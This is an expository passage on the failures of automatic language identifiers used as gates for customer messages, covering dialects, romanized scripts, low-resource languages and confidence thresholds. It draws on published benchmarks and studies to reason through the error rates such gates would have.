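A gate can also turn away people who write in a dialect of a covered language. The best-documented example is African-American English, which has its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Many people reflect that pronunciation in their spelling online. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) studied 59 million tweets sent in the United States in 2013. They linked each tweet's location to census data on the neighborhood and trained a statistical model to learn which words are typical of which demographic groups. They then used the model to select 830,000 tweets whose language was associated with African-American neighborhoods and 7.3 million whose language was associated with white ones.

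The open-source identifier langid.py, popular at the time, labelled 13.2% of the African-American tweets as not English, compared with 7.6% of the white ones. The figures for Twitter's own identifier were 8.4% and 5.9%. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor then read 300 of the tweets labelled non-English from both groups and found only three that were clearly in another language. If a gate for English had used these labels, almost all of its refusals in this sample would have been wrong.

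They also found a way to correct most of the errors. When langid.py labelled a tweet as not English, they changed the label to English if their own model attributed at least 90% of the tweet to vocabulary typical of African-American, Hispanic or white neighborhoods. On tweets from the following year that were strongly associated with African-American English, this raised the share labelled English from 80.1% to 99.5%. For the white group, the share rose from 96.8% to 99.9%.

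This correction worked because the model had learned from the kind of English that langid.py had missed. In the samples that Blodgett and colleagues checked by hand, every tweet labelled English was English. But most tweets from the United States are in English, so this is weak evidence about how many messages in other languages the corrected identifier would admit.

*Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, a follow-up study of 20,000 tweets, found the accuracy gap on very short messages mentioned earlier. Among tweets of at most five words or other tokens, Twitter's identifier recognized 54.0% of the African-American tweets as English and 73.7% of the white ones. A gate using this identifier would have refused 46% of the first group and 26% of the second. Tweets this short made up 41.7% of all the African-American tweets.

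On tweets of more than 15 words, langid.py was right for 96.2% of the African-American tweets and 99.8% of the white ones. This corresponds to 95 refusals out of 2,500 in the first group and 5 out of 2,500 in the second, a difference that is easy to overlook in the accuracy figures. Twitter's identifier did slightly better on the African-American tweets of this length than on the white ones.

Wrong labels can also have high confidence scores. Langid.py labelled the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. ("Den" means "then", and "finna" means "about to".) Requiring a minimum confidence score would not have stopped a gate from refusing this tweet.

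These identifiers are all old, and newer evidence is mixed. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automatic filters that developers use to select training text, including language filters. On web text, 13 of the 16 were more likely to remove African-American English than mainstream white English. The study compares standardized scores, so it doesn't give refusal rates for a gate. It also used the statistical model from 2016 to select its texts. Speakers of African-American English checked texts from another web corpus that the model had rated at least 80% likely to be in the dialect, and found features of the dialect in less than a third. The comparison may therefore partly reflect other differences between the texts.

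*Dolma* (2024), which describes a large English training corpus, reports a more favorable result for other varieties of English. Its creators ran a fastText identifier on a collection of spoken and written English from nine countries. With a minimum confidence of 0.5, the identifier recognized every document as English, and at 0.9 it still recognized a majority. But these were whole documents, which contain much more text than a customer's message, and the collection represents national varieties of English, so the result is weak evidence that a gate would admit a five-word question in African-American English.

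## Romanized text and unexpected spelling

African-American English is written in the usual script for English, but a Hindi speaker at the pharmacy may type Hindi in Latin letters instead of Devanagari. She might ask, "Kya main is antibiotic ke saath ibuprofen le sakti hoon?" ("Can I take ibuprofen with this antibiotic?"). Apart from the two words for medicines, this is ordinary Hindi.

On some services, people usually write Hindi in romanized form, meaning in Latin letters. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) examined WhatsApp messages that mothers, pregnant women and caregivers sent to a maternal health organization in India, and found that 83% of the Hindi and 73% of the Telugu was romanized. A gate that accepted Hindi only in Devanagari would have refused about five out of six Hindi messages.

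### Why people type in Latin letters

The habit began because early phones often couldn't display or type non-Latin scripts properly. *Writing Across the World's Languages* (2019), a paper on Google's phone keyboard, describes how this led to "online" spellings of Arabic and Hindi, such as "keif 7alak?" for the Arabic "how are you?". According to *Phonetic and Visual Priors for Decipherment of Informal Romanization* (Ryskina, Gormley and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2020), Russian speakers also romanize, either for convenience or because a device doesn't support Cyrillic.

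Better keyboards haven't ended the habit. Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, surveyed 189 Arabic speakers. Many of those who explained their views said that Latin letters were faster to type, or that they could mix languages without switching keyboards. Others pointed out that some Arabs abroad can't read the Arabic script. In each of the five countries with enough responses, more people had reduced their use of romanized Arabic than had increased it, but some in Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia still preferred it to the Arabic script. (The survey spread through social media and research mailing lists, so it doesn't represent the population of any of these countries.)

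### Many spellings and no script to go by

Most of these languages have no standard spelling in Latin letters, so people improvise. According to Ryskina and colleagues, they mainly choose letters that sound or look like the originals. The Russian word "хорошо" ("good") can become "horosho" by sound or "xopowo" by appearance. People also combine the two methods, as in "4to mowet bit' ly4we?" ("What can be better?"), where "4" stands for the similar-looking Cyrillic letter "ч".

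In romanized text, Arabic speakers use digits for sounds that English and French lack. Keleg and colleagues cite a collection of Algerian comments with 69 spellings of the phrase for "God willing". Still, the spelling follows patterns. In that collection, people wrote "ch" roughly ten times as often as "sh" for the same sound. Spelling also differs between dialects, and Arabic speakers can generally recognize romanized text from their own dialect even when other dialects share its words.

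An identifier can use such regularities only if it has learned from romanized text and if earlier steps leave them intact. Removing digits before identification made identifiers more robust in the CommonLID comparison described earlier, but it would turn "7abibi" ("my love") into "abibi".

Romanization also removes the script, which is often an identifier's strongest clue. Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu uses the Perso-Arabic script, so a single character is usually enough to separate them. In Latin letters, the two languages share an alphabet and many character sequences. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word for "complete", which people write as "sampoorn", "samporan", "sampuran" or "sumpoorn". All four spellings occur in both Hindi and Urdu.

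A romanized sentence made up of such words is like the Czech and Slovak sentences that are correct in both languages. Romanization removes the native script, which would have shown which language the writer was using.

### A benchmark in two scripts

Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan (2023), in *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam*, measured how romanization affects identification of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. Of the common identifiers at the time, only CLD3 had a label for a romanized Indian language, Hindi. The researchers therefore built a benchmark in native and Latin scripts and trained their own identifier, IndicLID, which checks whether a text is mostly in Latin letters and then uses a separate classifier for each case.

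For about half of the romanized languages, the test sentences came from *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (2020), which presented a collection of Wikipedia sentences that people had rewritten in Latin letters. For the others, annotators romanized sentences in whatever way felt natural to them. Madhani and colleagues had hardly any romanized text to train on, so they romanized their native-script training data with a transliteration model, which converts text from one script to another.

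| Test text | Accuracy of IndicLID |
|---|---|
| Native scripts | 98.6% |
| Romanized by people | 80.4% |
| The same romanized test, produced by the transliteration model | 96.0% |

The last two rows contain the same sentences. The transliteration model that produced the easier version also produced the training text, and it always spelled a given word the same way. The score of 96.0% therefore mostly shows how well the identifier had learned the model's spelling. A developer who tested a gate only on machine-romanized messages would expect about 4% wrong labels but would get nearly 20% on text romanized by people.

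Accuracy also varied widely between languages. IndicLID recognized 97% of the romanized Kannada sentences, but only 53% of the Hindi and 46% of the Urdu. It most often confused Hindi with close relatives such as Maithili, Urdu and Punjabi.

The published precision and recall give a rough idea of how a gate for Hindi would perform with IndicLID. There were 4,606 Hindi sentences, and IndicLID labelled 2,456 of them correctly. A precision of 77% means that it also labelled about 730 sentences in other languages as Hindi. Even if all of these were Urdu, they would be only 17% of the Urdu sentences, although IndicLID mislabelled more than half of the Urdu. Most of its errors on romanized Hindi and Urdu would therefore lead the gate to refuse the text. That would be wrong for the Hindi but right for the Urdu. (IndicLID also has an English label, so a gate that covers English as well might admit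 more of both.)

Customers' messages could easily be harder to classify than these sentences. IndicLID did worst on texts of fewer than ten words. The researchers had also removed about 7% of the sentences in the existing collection, because they contained only names or English loan words or annotators couldn't tell the language. A short question made up mostly of a medicine's name is much like the sentences they removed.

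### Training on varied spellings

Benton and colleagues kept the same native-script training sentences but romanized them with more variation. They trained a simple transliteration model on lists of words with spellings that people had used. For each word in the training text, the model produced the eight most likely spellings, each with a probability. The researchers then drew one of the eight at random every time the word occurred. For example, the Hindi word for "last" in "last year" could appear as "pichhale" in one sentence and "pichle" in another.

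They made ten such versions of the training text and added them to the original. They also tried adding harvested text, romanized text that people had published on the web. The table compares a fastText identifier with mT5-large, a much bigger transformer, on the benchmark's human-romanized sentences.

| Training text | fastText, F1 | mT5-large, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with one spelling per word | 71.6% | 73.1% |
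| With varied spellings added | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| With varied spellings and harvested text added | 88.2% | 87.1% |

The previous best published result was IndicLID's 74.7%, which relied on a transformer for difficult texts. Comparing it with 85.4% understates the effect of the new training text because the model also changed. With fastText alone, training on varied spellings raised F1 by 13.8 percentage points, while switching to the larger model without changing the training text raised it by only 1.5.

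A larger model doesn't solve the problem because it learns from the same single spelling of each word. If the training text always has "pichhale", neither model learns from that word that "chl" in "pichle" can be a sign of Hindi. Another experiment supports this explanation. On a separate development set of human-romanized sentences, fastText's accuracy was 81.3% when the transliteration model always chose its most likely spelling and 88.2% when it drew spellings at random.

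A small word list with varied spellings led to a better language identifier than a much larger list with little variation. The smaller list covered 265,000 words with an average of 2.8 spellings each, while the larger one covered over 18 million words with barely more than one spelling each.

The quality of the harvested text also mattered. One web collection improved the results, while another made the original identifier slightly worse. Even the useful collection had only 30 sentences labelled as romanized Sindhi, and at least one was a garbled hotel advertisement.

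The remaining errors are still concentrated in a few languages. The next table shows results from fastText without harvested text for some of the 11 languages in the development set, which had 1,000 sentences per language.

| Language | Recall, original training | Recall, varied spellings | Precision, varied spellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 59.9% | 85.7% | 81.2% |
| Urdu | 42.8% | 64.6% | 87.4% |
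| Sindhi | 69.8% | 86.2% | 86.0% |
| Punjabi | 86.5% | 92.9% | 88.6% |
| Marathi | 87.1% | 87.3% | 96.1% |
| Tamil | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The improved identifier still missed more than a third of the Urdu sentences. It also labelled about 198 sentences in other languages as Hindi. If all of those were Urdu, a gate for Hindi would admit about a fifth of the Urdu sentences. The original identifier correctly labelled one sentence about the founding of Colombia as Urdu, but the improved one labelled it Hindi. The sentence contains "jamhooriya", an Urdu word for "republic", but nearly all of its other words occur in both languages.

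The sentences that both versions got wrong were often very short, with a median length of 3 words or other tokens, compared with 12 for those that both got right. Many of the misidentified sentences also contained names or English words.

The improvement would still be substantial for the pharmacy. Suppose it receives 1,000 messages in Hindi, 830 of them romanized, as in the maternal health data. With IndicLID's recall of 53%, the gate would wrongly refuse up to 387 of the romanized messages. A recall of 85.7% would reduce that to at most 119. The actual difference may be smaller, because the 85.7% comes from an easier test that leaves out Maithili, one of the languages most easily confused with Hindi.

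### What a score of zero leaves open

Identifiers without this kind of training can fail completely. Tichý and Libovický tested this in CHALIS with Bulgarian, Macedonian, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian text that the identifiers had labelled almost perfectly in Cyrillic. They automatically converted the text to Latin letters with English-style spelling. They also converted Russian text using Czech spelling.

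fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID had an F1 of zero in every one of these cases. CLD3 reached 0.76 for Russian and 0.68 for Bulgarian with English-style spelling, but failed on Macedonian and Serbian. The likely reason for the difference is that CLD3 has separate labels for Russian and Bulgarian in Latin letters. All four identifiers also scored zero on Kazakh text converted from Cyrillic to the Arabic script, which Kazakh speakers used before the Soviet period.

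This text was also machine-made, but that probably didn't inflate the identifiers' measured accuracy, because nobody had trained them on the same conversion. People who romanize Russian also use other spellings, so the results don't give an error rate for real messages.

The zeros mean that the identifiers never returned the right language, but they don't show which labels the identifiers returned instead. The pharmacy's gate would correctly refuse romanized Russian if it were labelled as Croatian, but would wrongly admit it if it were labelled as English.

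A few studies report which labels identifiers assign to romanized text. Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Distinguishing Romanized Hindi from Romanized Urdu*, note that identifiers that recognize romanized Hindi and Urdu at all typically conflate the two. With such an identifier, a gate that accepts only Hindi would either admit romanized Urdu or refuse romanized Hindi, depending on which label the identifier usually assigns.

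*NusaAksara* (2025), a benchmark for Indonesia's traditional scripts, reports a similar problem with the Arabic script. Jawi and Pegon are Arabic-based scripts for languages such as Malay and Javanese, and identifiers mislabelled text in them as Arabic. A gate that used such an identifier to admit only Arabic would also admit text in these unrelated languages. A simple script check wouldn't catch the error, because the label matches the script.

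None of these studies reports how often a general identifier such as GlotLID labels romanized Hindi as English, which is the figure the pharmacy needs most. Admitting a message mislabeled this way would be correct if the pharmacy's evidence for Hindi also covers romanized Hindi. Whether it does is a separate question, since Khullar and colleagues found that language models handle romanized health messages less well. Even if it does, a system that chooses its harmful-content filter by the label would use the English filter on Hindi text. The developer therefore has to collect romanized messages from real customers and record the label each one gets, as well as whether it is correct.

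### Missing accents and casual spelling

Smaller changes in spelling cause fewer errors. When Tichý and Libovický removed the accents and other marks from Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese text, most of the identifiers still had an F1 above 0.80. But even with perfect precision, an F1 of 0.80 means a recall of 67%, so a gate that accepts only that language would wrongly refuse a third of the messages written in it. Spanish has far fewer accented letters than Vietnamese, so leaving out Spanish accents probably causes fewer errors, but CHALIS didn't test this.

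Missing accents can also make a language look like an unrelated one. In *Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis*, the classifier made few errors on short Romanian texts with accents, but confused Romanian with German without them. A gate that covered German but not Romanian could then wrongly admit a Romanian message written without accents.

Text in a language's usual script can also contain abbreviations, slang and misspellings. Ojo and colleagues compared identifiers on professionally translated sentences and on tweets. For the languages with the most data, GlotLID's average F1 was 99.7% on the translations and 75.4% on the tweets. Spelling explains only part of this gap, because the two tests cover different languages and some of the tweets mix languages. Tichý and Libovický found that deliberately disguised spelling also lowers accuracy.

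## Low-resource and unlisted languages taken for larger ones

An identifier can also mislabel a long, correctly spelled message because the message is in a small language. Some small languages have a label but little training text. OpenLID's training data, for example, had 532 lines of South Azerbaijani. Others, such as Louisiana Creole, have no label in the leading identifiers.

Developers may be able to raise recall for a listed language by adding training text, and they can test whether it has improved. Recall for an unlisted language is always zero, however well the identifier handles other languages. A gate can still refuse a message in an unlisted language, but only if the wrong label assigned to the message is also outside the declared scope.

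### How small languages lose their labels

For many small languages, most of the available digital text is religious, often a Bible translation. An identifier trained on such text may treat character sequences from words like "Jehovah" as strong signs of the language. A question about ibuprofen contains none of these sequences. If the sequences it does contain are more common in the training text for a larger related language, the identifier labels the message as that language.

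*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a web corpus in almost 200 languages, sorted with the second version of the OpenLID language identifier. In up to 25 of these languages, more than half of the documents came from biblical websites. For Bemba, a language of Zambia, the share was 100%. The web may contain little else in these languages, but an identifier trained mainly on religious text would also tend to miss other kinds of text.

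Unequal amounts of training text add to the problem, as with the sentences shared by Czech and Slovak. In *ConLID*, Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues (2025) trained identifiers on 2,099 languages, with at most 100,000 sentences per language. A character sequence that occurs in 1% of sentences appears 1,000 times in a language with 100,000 sentences but only five times in a related language with 500, so the identifier learns to treat it as a sign of the larger language.

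Foroutan and colleagues tested a standard fastText-style identifier on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its average F1 was 90.7% for the 330 languages with at least 10,000 training sentences and 73.8% for the 30 with fewer. Languages with more kinds of training text also tended to do better, though the 95 languages with only Bible text for training still had an average F1 of 78.2%.

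An identifier that has no label for a language has to assign it another language's label, as with the Asturian message earlier. Fedorova and colleagues found a real case in the same human rights translations. Four of the seven translations listed as Occitan were actually in Francoprovençal, a separate language spoken nearby. The second version of OpenLID had no label for Francoprovençal, and it labelled 31% of the "Occitan" samples as Ligurian, a Romance language of northwestern Italy.

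Language identifiers often mistake a small language for a larger relative, even when they have a label for the small one. Fedorova and colleagues tested OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID on Ligurian, Venetian and Friulian, three small languages of Italy. Both identifiers recognized about three quarters of the samples, and they most often mistook Venetian for Italian. A gate that accepted Italian but not Venetian would wrongly admit those Venetian texts.

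A script check would rarely catch such errors. The main ConLID identifier made 3,448 errors on the human rights translations, and in 99.6% of them the predicted language used the same script as the correct one. Most of the wrong predictions were languages with at least 10,000 training sentences.

### Labels that collect unrelated text

Text that fits no label well still has to get one, and the same label may often be the closest fit. That label is then applied to unlisted languages, program code and garbled characters. Fedorova and colleagues call this the "trash bin phenomenon" and cite Ligurian in HPLT 3.0 as an example. The corpus builders had removed much of the unwanted text with filtering rules and a minimum confidence of 0.5, but a lot of it can still remain under some labels. In the published corpus, 76% of the Ligurian documents came from Wikipedia, so the unrelated text may be a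 minority of what remained.

For the pharmacy, a trash-bin label outside the declared scope is mostly harmless. If the identifier labels a Francoprovençal question as Ligurian, the gate correctly refuses it. But unusual messages in covered languages can also get such a label and be refused. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues list several errors of this kind by GlotLID, which labelled a line of English football tags ("Champions League, Liverpool F.C., Real Madrid C.F.") as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and a Spanish product listing for a pepper mill as Finnish. A trash-bin label inside the scope would be far more dangerous, because the gate would then admit much of the text that the identifier can't identify.

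The quality of a small language's corpus is weak evidence of how its label would affect a gate. Oepen and colleagues had speakers check random HPLT 3.0 documents in 23 languages. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of documents in the wrong language.

| Label | Documents in another language |
|---|---|
| English | 0–1% |
| Spanish | 0–1% |
| Hindi | 0–4% |
| Yoruba | 4–11% |
| Asturian | 19–31% |
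| Bosnian | 66–75% |

Many of the misplaced documents in the Asturian corpus were Spanish, but even a tiny error rate could have caused this, because HPLT 3.0 has 725 million Spanish documents. If OpenLID labelled one in 100,000 of them as Asturian, about 7,250 would end up in the much smaller Asturian corpus. At the same rate, the pharmacy's gate would wrongly refuse only ten of every million Spanish messages.

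Oepen and colleagues also compared each document's label with automatic labels for its individual segments. In the documents labelled Awadhi, a language of northern India related to Hindi, 24% of the segments were labelled Awadhi and 65% Hindi. For documents labelled Sicilian, the figures were 2% Sicilian and 76% Italian. Either many of the documents were really in the larger language, or the labels for the short segments were wrong. In the second case, the pharmacy's gate could admit Awadhi questions as Hindi, because its messages are short too.

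### A test on web text labelled by speakers

For CommonLID, published in January 2026, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues asked volunteers to mark the parts of web pages that were in a language they knew. More than eighty people contributed, and the benchmark has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties. The table shows the average F1 of the eight identifiers, with each variety counted equally. An identifier scores zero on any variety it has no label for.

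| Identifier | Varieties covered | F1 on those | F1 on all 109 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96 | 68.6 | 60.4 |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 57.8 | 46.4 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| fastText (218-language model) | 74 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| Franc | 70 | 61.3 | 39.3 |
| CLD2 | 68 | 79.3 | 49.5 |
| CLD3 | 55 | 66.2 | 34.3 |
| AfroLID | 23 | 43.5 | 9.2 |

GlotLID's two scores differ because it has no label for 13 of the varieties (68.6 × 96 / 109 = 60.4). CLD2 has the highest score on the varieties it covers, but it covers fewer varieties and leaves out many of the smaller languages. Its developers also trained it on web pages, the same kind of text used in the test.

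GlotLID's 68.6 is an average of its F1 scores for 109 varieties, all weighted equally, so it doesn't mean that GlotLID mislabels a third of web text. Of those varieties, 31 have fewer than 100 lines, and Polish has just one. If an identifier labels that line correctly but also labels ten of the other 373,229 lines as Polish, its F1 for Polish is only 2 / (2 + 10), or 17%, and this counts as much as its F1 for the 43,189 lines of Uzbek. Some of the errors may also be mistakes in the test. GlotLID identified one line labelled Uzbek in the test as Uyghur, and the line does appear to be Uyghur in Latin letters.

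In other ways the test is probably too easy. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found the web pages with existing identifiers, including three of the eight they tested. Text that no identifier recognizes therefore had little chance of getting into the benchmark. They acknowledge this limitation, but a random sample of the web would have contained almost no text in most of these languages.

The way they cleaned the data matters even more for a gate that covers English. Many lines marked as other languages were really English, so they ran langid.py and removed short lines it labelled English, along with longer lines it labelled English with a probability above 0.7. They had to exempt Scottish Gaelic, Irish, Nigerian Pidgin, Southern Sotho and Shona because the filter wrongly flagged too many lines in these languages. Langid.py has to choose from only 97 labels, which probably explains part of this.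 An English gate with the same identifier and cut-off would have wrongly admitted those lines.

For the other languages, the filter may also have removed genuine lines that langid.py mistook for English. Those lines are the most likely to get past an English gate, so CommonLID probably understates how often identifiers mistake small languages for English. The exemptions only partly offset this, since the final benchmark has just one line of Irish and two of Nigerian Pidgin. The pharmacy's developer would need a separate collection of small-language messages that resemble English, checked by speakers rather than by another identifier.

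### Large language models as identifiers

In the comparison of OpenAI models with GlotLID mentioned earlier, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used about 15,000 texts from CommonLID and five other test sets, and gave the models no worked examples. The table shows the average F1.

| Languages tested | GlotLID | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 languages covered by most identifiers | 93.5 | 89.0 | 91.8 |
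| African languages | 90.6 | 57.3 | 66.6 |
| 1,351 languages | 90.0 | 62.0 | 70.3 |

GPT-5 came close to GlotLID on the 76 common languages but was 24 points behind on the African ones. The comparison favours GlotLID because one test set consists of Bible translations, and GlotLID's training data for many small languages is mainly Bible text. The gap on everyday text in African languages could be much smaller.

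GPT-5 scored 9 points higher than GPT-4o on the African languages, so newer models may do even better. But some indirect evidence suggests that small languages remain difficult for them. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested the linguistic ability of six families of models, including Google's Gemma 4. In the languages with the least data, all six were right 60–69% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The largest version of Gemma 4 reached 98.9% in the languages with the most data. A model could still recognize a language it can't use well, so a developer should test a current model's language identification directly.

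A developer using the model as a safety gate would also need to know how often it labels African languages as English, and whether text inside a message, such as "this question is in Spanish", can change the label.

### From clean text to tweets

Ojo and colleagues' DIVERS-Bench results help separate the effects of missing labels, scarce training text and informal writing. The researchers sort languages by available data, from class 0 (almost none) to class 5 (the most). The next table shows the average F1 of GlotLID and CLD3 on FLORES and on SMOL, a collection of professional translations into low-resource languages.

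| Class | GlotLID, FLORES | CLD3, FLORES | GlotLID, SMOL | CLD3, SMOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.1 | 7.6 | 55.3 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 98.4 | 31.1 | 68.3 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 99.2 | 64.5 | 85.9 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 96.0 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 49.2 |
| 4 | 99.6 | 97.1 | – | – |
| 5 | 99.7 | 83.0 | 50.0 | 99.2 |

CLD3's low scores in the lower classes mostly reflect missing labels, because its average on the FLORES languages it covers is 95.5. GlotLID has labels for nearly all of the FLORES languages, and above class 0 its score hardly depends on the class. On clean text, having a label therefore seems to matter more than having a lot of training data. (GlotLID's 50.0 in the last row is an average over just two languages. CLD3 identified both almost perfectly, so one of GlotLID's language codes probably failed to match the test's.)

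When the average includes only the languages each identifier covers, much of the drop from FLORES to SMOL disappears, but a large drop on tweets remains.

| Identifier | FLORES | SMOL | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 95.7 | 87.1 | 71.8 |
| ConLID | 95.5 | 86.2 | 60.5 |
| OpenLID | 92.7 | 85.7 | 67.2 |
| CLD3 | 95.5 | 84.1 | 64.4 |
| langid.py | 91.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

The best identifier on tweets was langid.py, which is much older than GlotLID and covers far fewer languages. ConLID did worst in this table, although Foroutan and colleagues designed it to work on kinds of text it hadn't been trained on.

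ConLID represents a text with averaged vectors, as fastText does, but changes the training. Besides rewarding the correct label, the training brings the vectors of texts in the same language closer together and pushes those of different languages apart. For each text, it adds an error of

−log(S / (S + D))

Here S is the sum of exp(z · zₚ / τ) over the texts p in the same language, and D is the same sum over texts in other languages. The text's own vector is z, and the constant τ controls how strongly differences between dot products count. Suppose τ is 1 and there is one text of each kind. If both have a dot product of 1 with z, S and D are equal and the error is 0.69. If training raises the first dot product to 2 and lowers the second to 0, the error falls to 0.13. When the texts in one language include both a Bible verse and a news report, the identifier has to learn features that they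 share.

Each training step used only 128 sentences, far too few to represent 2,099 languages, so the training also compared each sentence with 2,048 recent ones. This raised the average F1 on the human rights translations by 3.2 percentage points for low-resource languages and by 0.7 for the others. Languages with only Bible text, the group with the clearest need, gained a modest 1.9 points. An identifier can't learn what a language looks like in other kinds of text by comparing Bible verses only with other Bible verses.

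Foroutan and colleagues also tried comparing each text mainly with texts of the same kind and script in other languages, so that religious vocabulary wouldn't help tell them apart. This worked slightly less well than comparing it with texts in any other language (89.6% against 90.1%). Neither result shows that ConLID would do well on a pharmacy's messages. The human rights translations are formal prose, and ConLID's score on tweets suggests that the improvement doesn't extend to informal writing.

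### Is language identification a solved problem?

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues dispute the claim that language identification is a solved problem, which they trace to Paul McNamee's 2005 paper "Language identification: a solved problem suitable for undergraduate instruction". Foroutan and colleagues cite the same paper for the narrower claim that simple supervised methods have practically solved the task for standard languages with a lot of data.

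The narrower claim is well supported for long, clean text. GlotLID's F1 is above 99% on FLORES for the two highest classes, and the speakers who checked HPLT 3.0 found almost no wrong labels among the English and Spanish documents. However, they checked whole web documents, which are much longer than a customer's question. Their check also measured precision, which is higher when a language is common on the web, and it doesn't show how many Spanish documents OpenLID missed.

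Automatic language identification is unreliable on informal text, even in large languages. In DIVERS-Bench, about 12,400 of the tweets are in two high-resource (class 5) languages, probably English and Spanish. The best of the eight identifiers had an average F1 of 78.8 on these tweets. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used six test sets, and no identifier scored above 75% on all of them, even when they counted only the languages it covers.

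### What extra labels do for a gate

A longer label set can help the pharmacy's gate even though the gate refuses all the added languages, because messages in untested languages are then more likely to get a label outside the scope. For example, if the identifier labels an Awadhi question as Maithili, the gate still correctly refuses it.

However, an identifier can also wrongly assign the new labels to messages in English, Spanish and Hindi. On the tweets in the two largest languages, langid.py scored an F1 of 78.8 with 97 labels, while GlotLID scored 75.4 with about 2,000. But the two identifiers also differ in method and training text, and in Radoła and colleagues' test on very short texts, shortening the list of labels alone made almost no difference. On the 76 common languages, GlotLID scored higher than CLD2 (91.6 against 84.7) despite having about twelve times as many labels, although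 this comparison includes the Bible texts that favour GlotLID.

Even a small loss of accuracy can affect many customers. Suppose the pharmacy again receives 970,000 messages in scope and 30,000 outside it. If extra labels cut the rate of wrong admission from 10% to 6%, they prevent 1,200 wrong admissions. If they also lower the share of in-scope messages that pass from 98% to 97.5%, they add 4,850 wrong refusals, or about four for each wrong admission prevented.

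The developer could remove labels that few customers need and that the identifier often gives to covered messages by mistake. That would be reasonable for Banjar if no customers write in it. But Spanish messages are most likely to be mislabeled as a close relative of Spanish, such as Asturian. Without the Asturian label, the gate would admit the Spanish messages that now get it, but probably also most of the Asturian ones.

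## Confidence thresholds and undecided inputs

A developer can also keep the label set unchanged and require a minimum confidence, called a threshold. Kargaran and colleagues label a text "undetermined" when GlotLID's confidence in the most likely label falls below the threshold. For a gate, such a message is an undecided input. The threshold is useful only if wrong labels tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

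### What a confidence of 0.9 means

An identifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Nine in ten of the labels it gives at a confidence of 0.9 are right, and six in ten of those it gives at 0.6. A developer can check this by grouping labelled test messages by confidence and counting the right labels in each group.

The softmax formula doesn't guarantee calibration. If two languages have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 0.73. If the scores are 4 and 2, it gets 0.88. Doubling every score raises the identifier's confidence but not its accuracy, because the same label still comes first. Training pulls the probabilities toward the true shares, as in the example of sentences shared by Czech and Slovak, but only for text like the training text.

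Measurements of calibration are scarce. Kargaran and colleagues call GlotLID's calibration acceptable, but they tested it on sentences held out from their own collection, which are much closer to its training text than a pharmacy's messages are. They left Franc out of their comparison partly because it often scores its first choice 1.0 and several other languages close to 1.0. With such an identifier, a threshold of 0.9 would stop almost nothing. *What Language is This?* describes a "calibrated" version of its identifier that raises the average F1 from 0.933 to 0.956, but F1 only counts right and wrong labels and doesn't show whether labels given with a confidence of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

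Languages that an identifier has no label for are the worst case, because every label they get is wrong. Suppose an identifier gives 1,000 labels at a confidence of 0.9 and 900 are right. If it has no label for Asturian and then labels 100 Asturian messages as Spanish at 0.9, the share of correct labels at that confidence falls from 90% to 82% (900 of 1,100), and the share for the Asturian messages is zero.

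A confidence threshold may help little with text in languages that an identifier has no label for. In Kargaran and colleagues' comparison on FLORES, such text lowered CLD3's average F1 over 96 languages to 0.75, and a threshold of 0.7 raised it to only 0.80. Either many of these texts still got a confidence above 0.7, or the threshold also removed many correct labels. fastText's 176-language model improved from 0.78 to 0.82 with a threshold of 0.3, then fell back to 0.80 at 0.5. GlotLID, which has labels for nearly all the languages in the test, scored 0.98 on CLD3's 96 languages with no threshold. For keeping out untested languages, a longer label set looks like a better first step than a higher threshold.

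### The cost of not deciding

The theory of when a classifier should decline to answer comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) allowed the machine to reject a character, meaning decline to name it, and weighted errors, rejections and correct readings separately. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) presents the best rule for rejection and relates the error rate to the share of cases rejected.

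The rule follows from comparing two costs. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a right one costs nothing and declining to answer costs c. If the most likely label has a probability p of being right, using it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Declining is cheaper when c is less than 1 − p, which is the same as

p < 1 − c

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a rule for any number of classes that sets the threshold at 0.8 when declining is a fifth as bad as an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same threshold to show that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The identifier's confidence can therefore be somewhat inaccurate without doing harm, as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold.

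But the rule assumes that p is the true probability, which is usually unknown (*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, 2010). *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Corpus builders have found that languages do need different thresholds. For *FineWeb2*, the researchers trained language models on web text selected with various thresholds. Arabic and Russian did best above 0.8 and Swahili at around 0.3, even though that threshold still removed almost 65% of the Swahili data. They settled on a formula:

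threshold = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation))

The threshold for a language is the median confidence score of text labelled as that language, minus the standard deviation of those scores, and is kept between 0.3 and 0.9. For example, a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10 give a threshold of 0.85.

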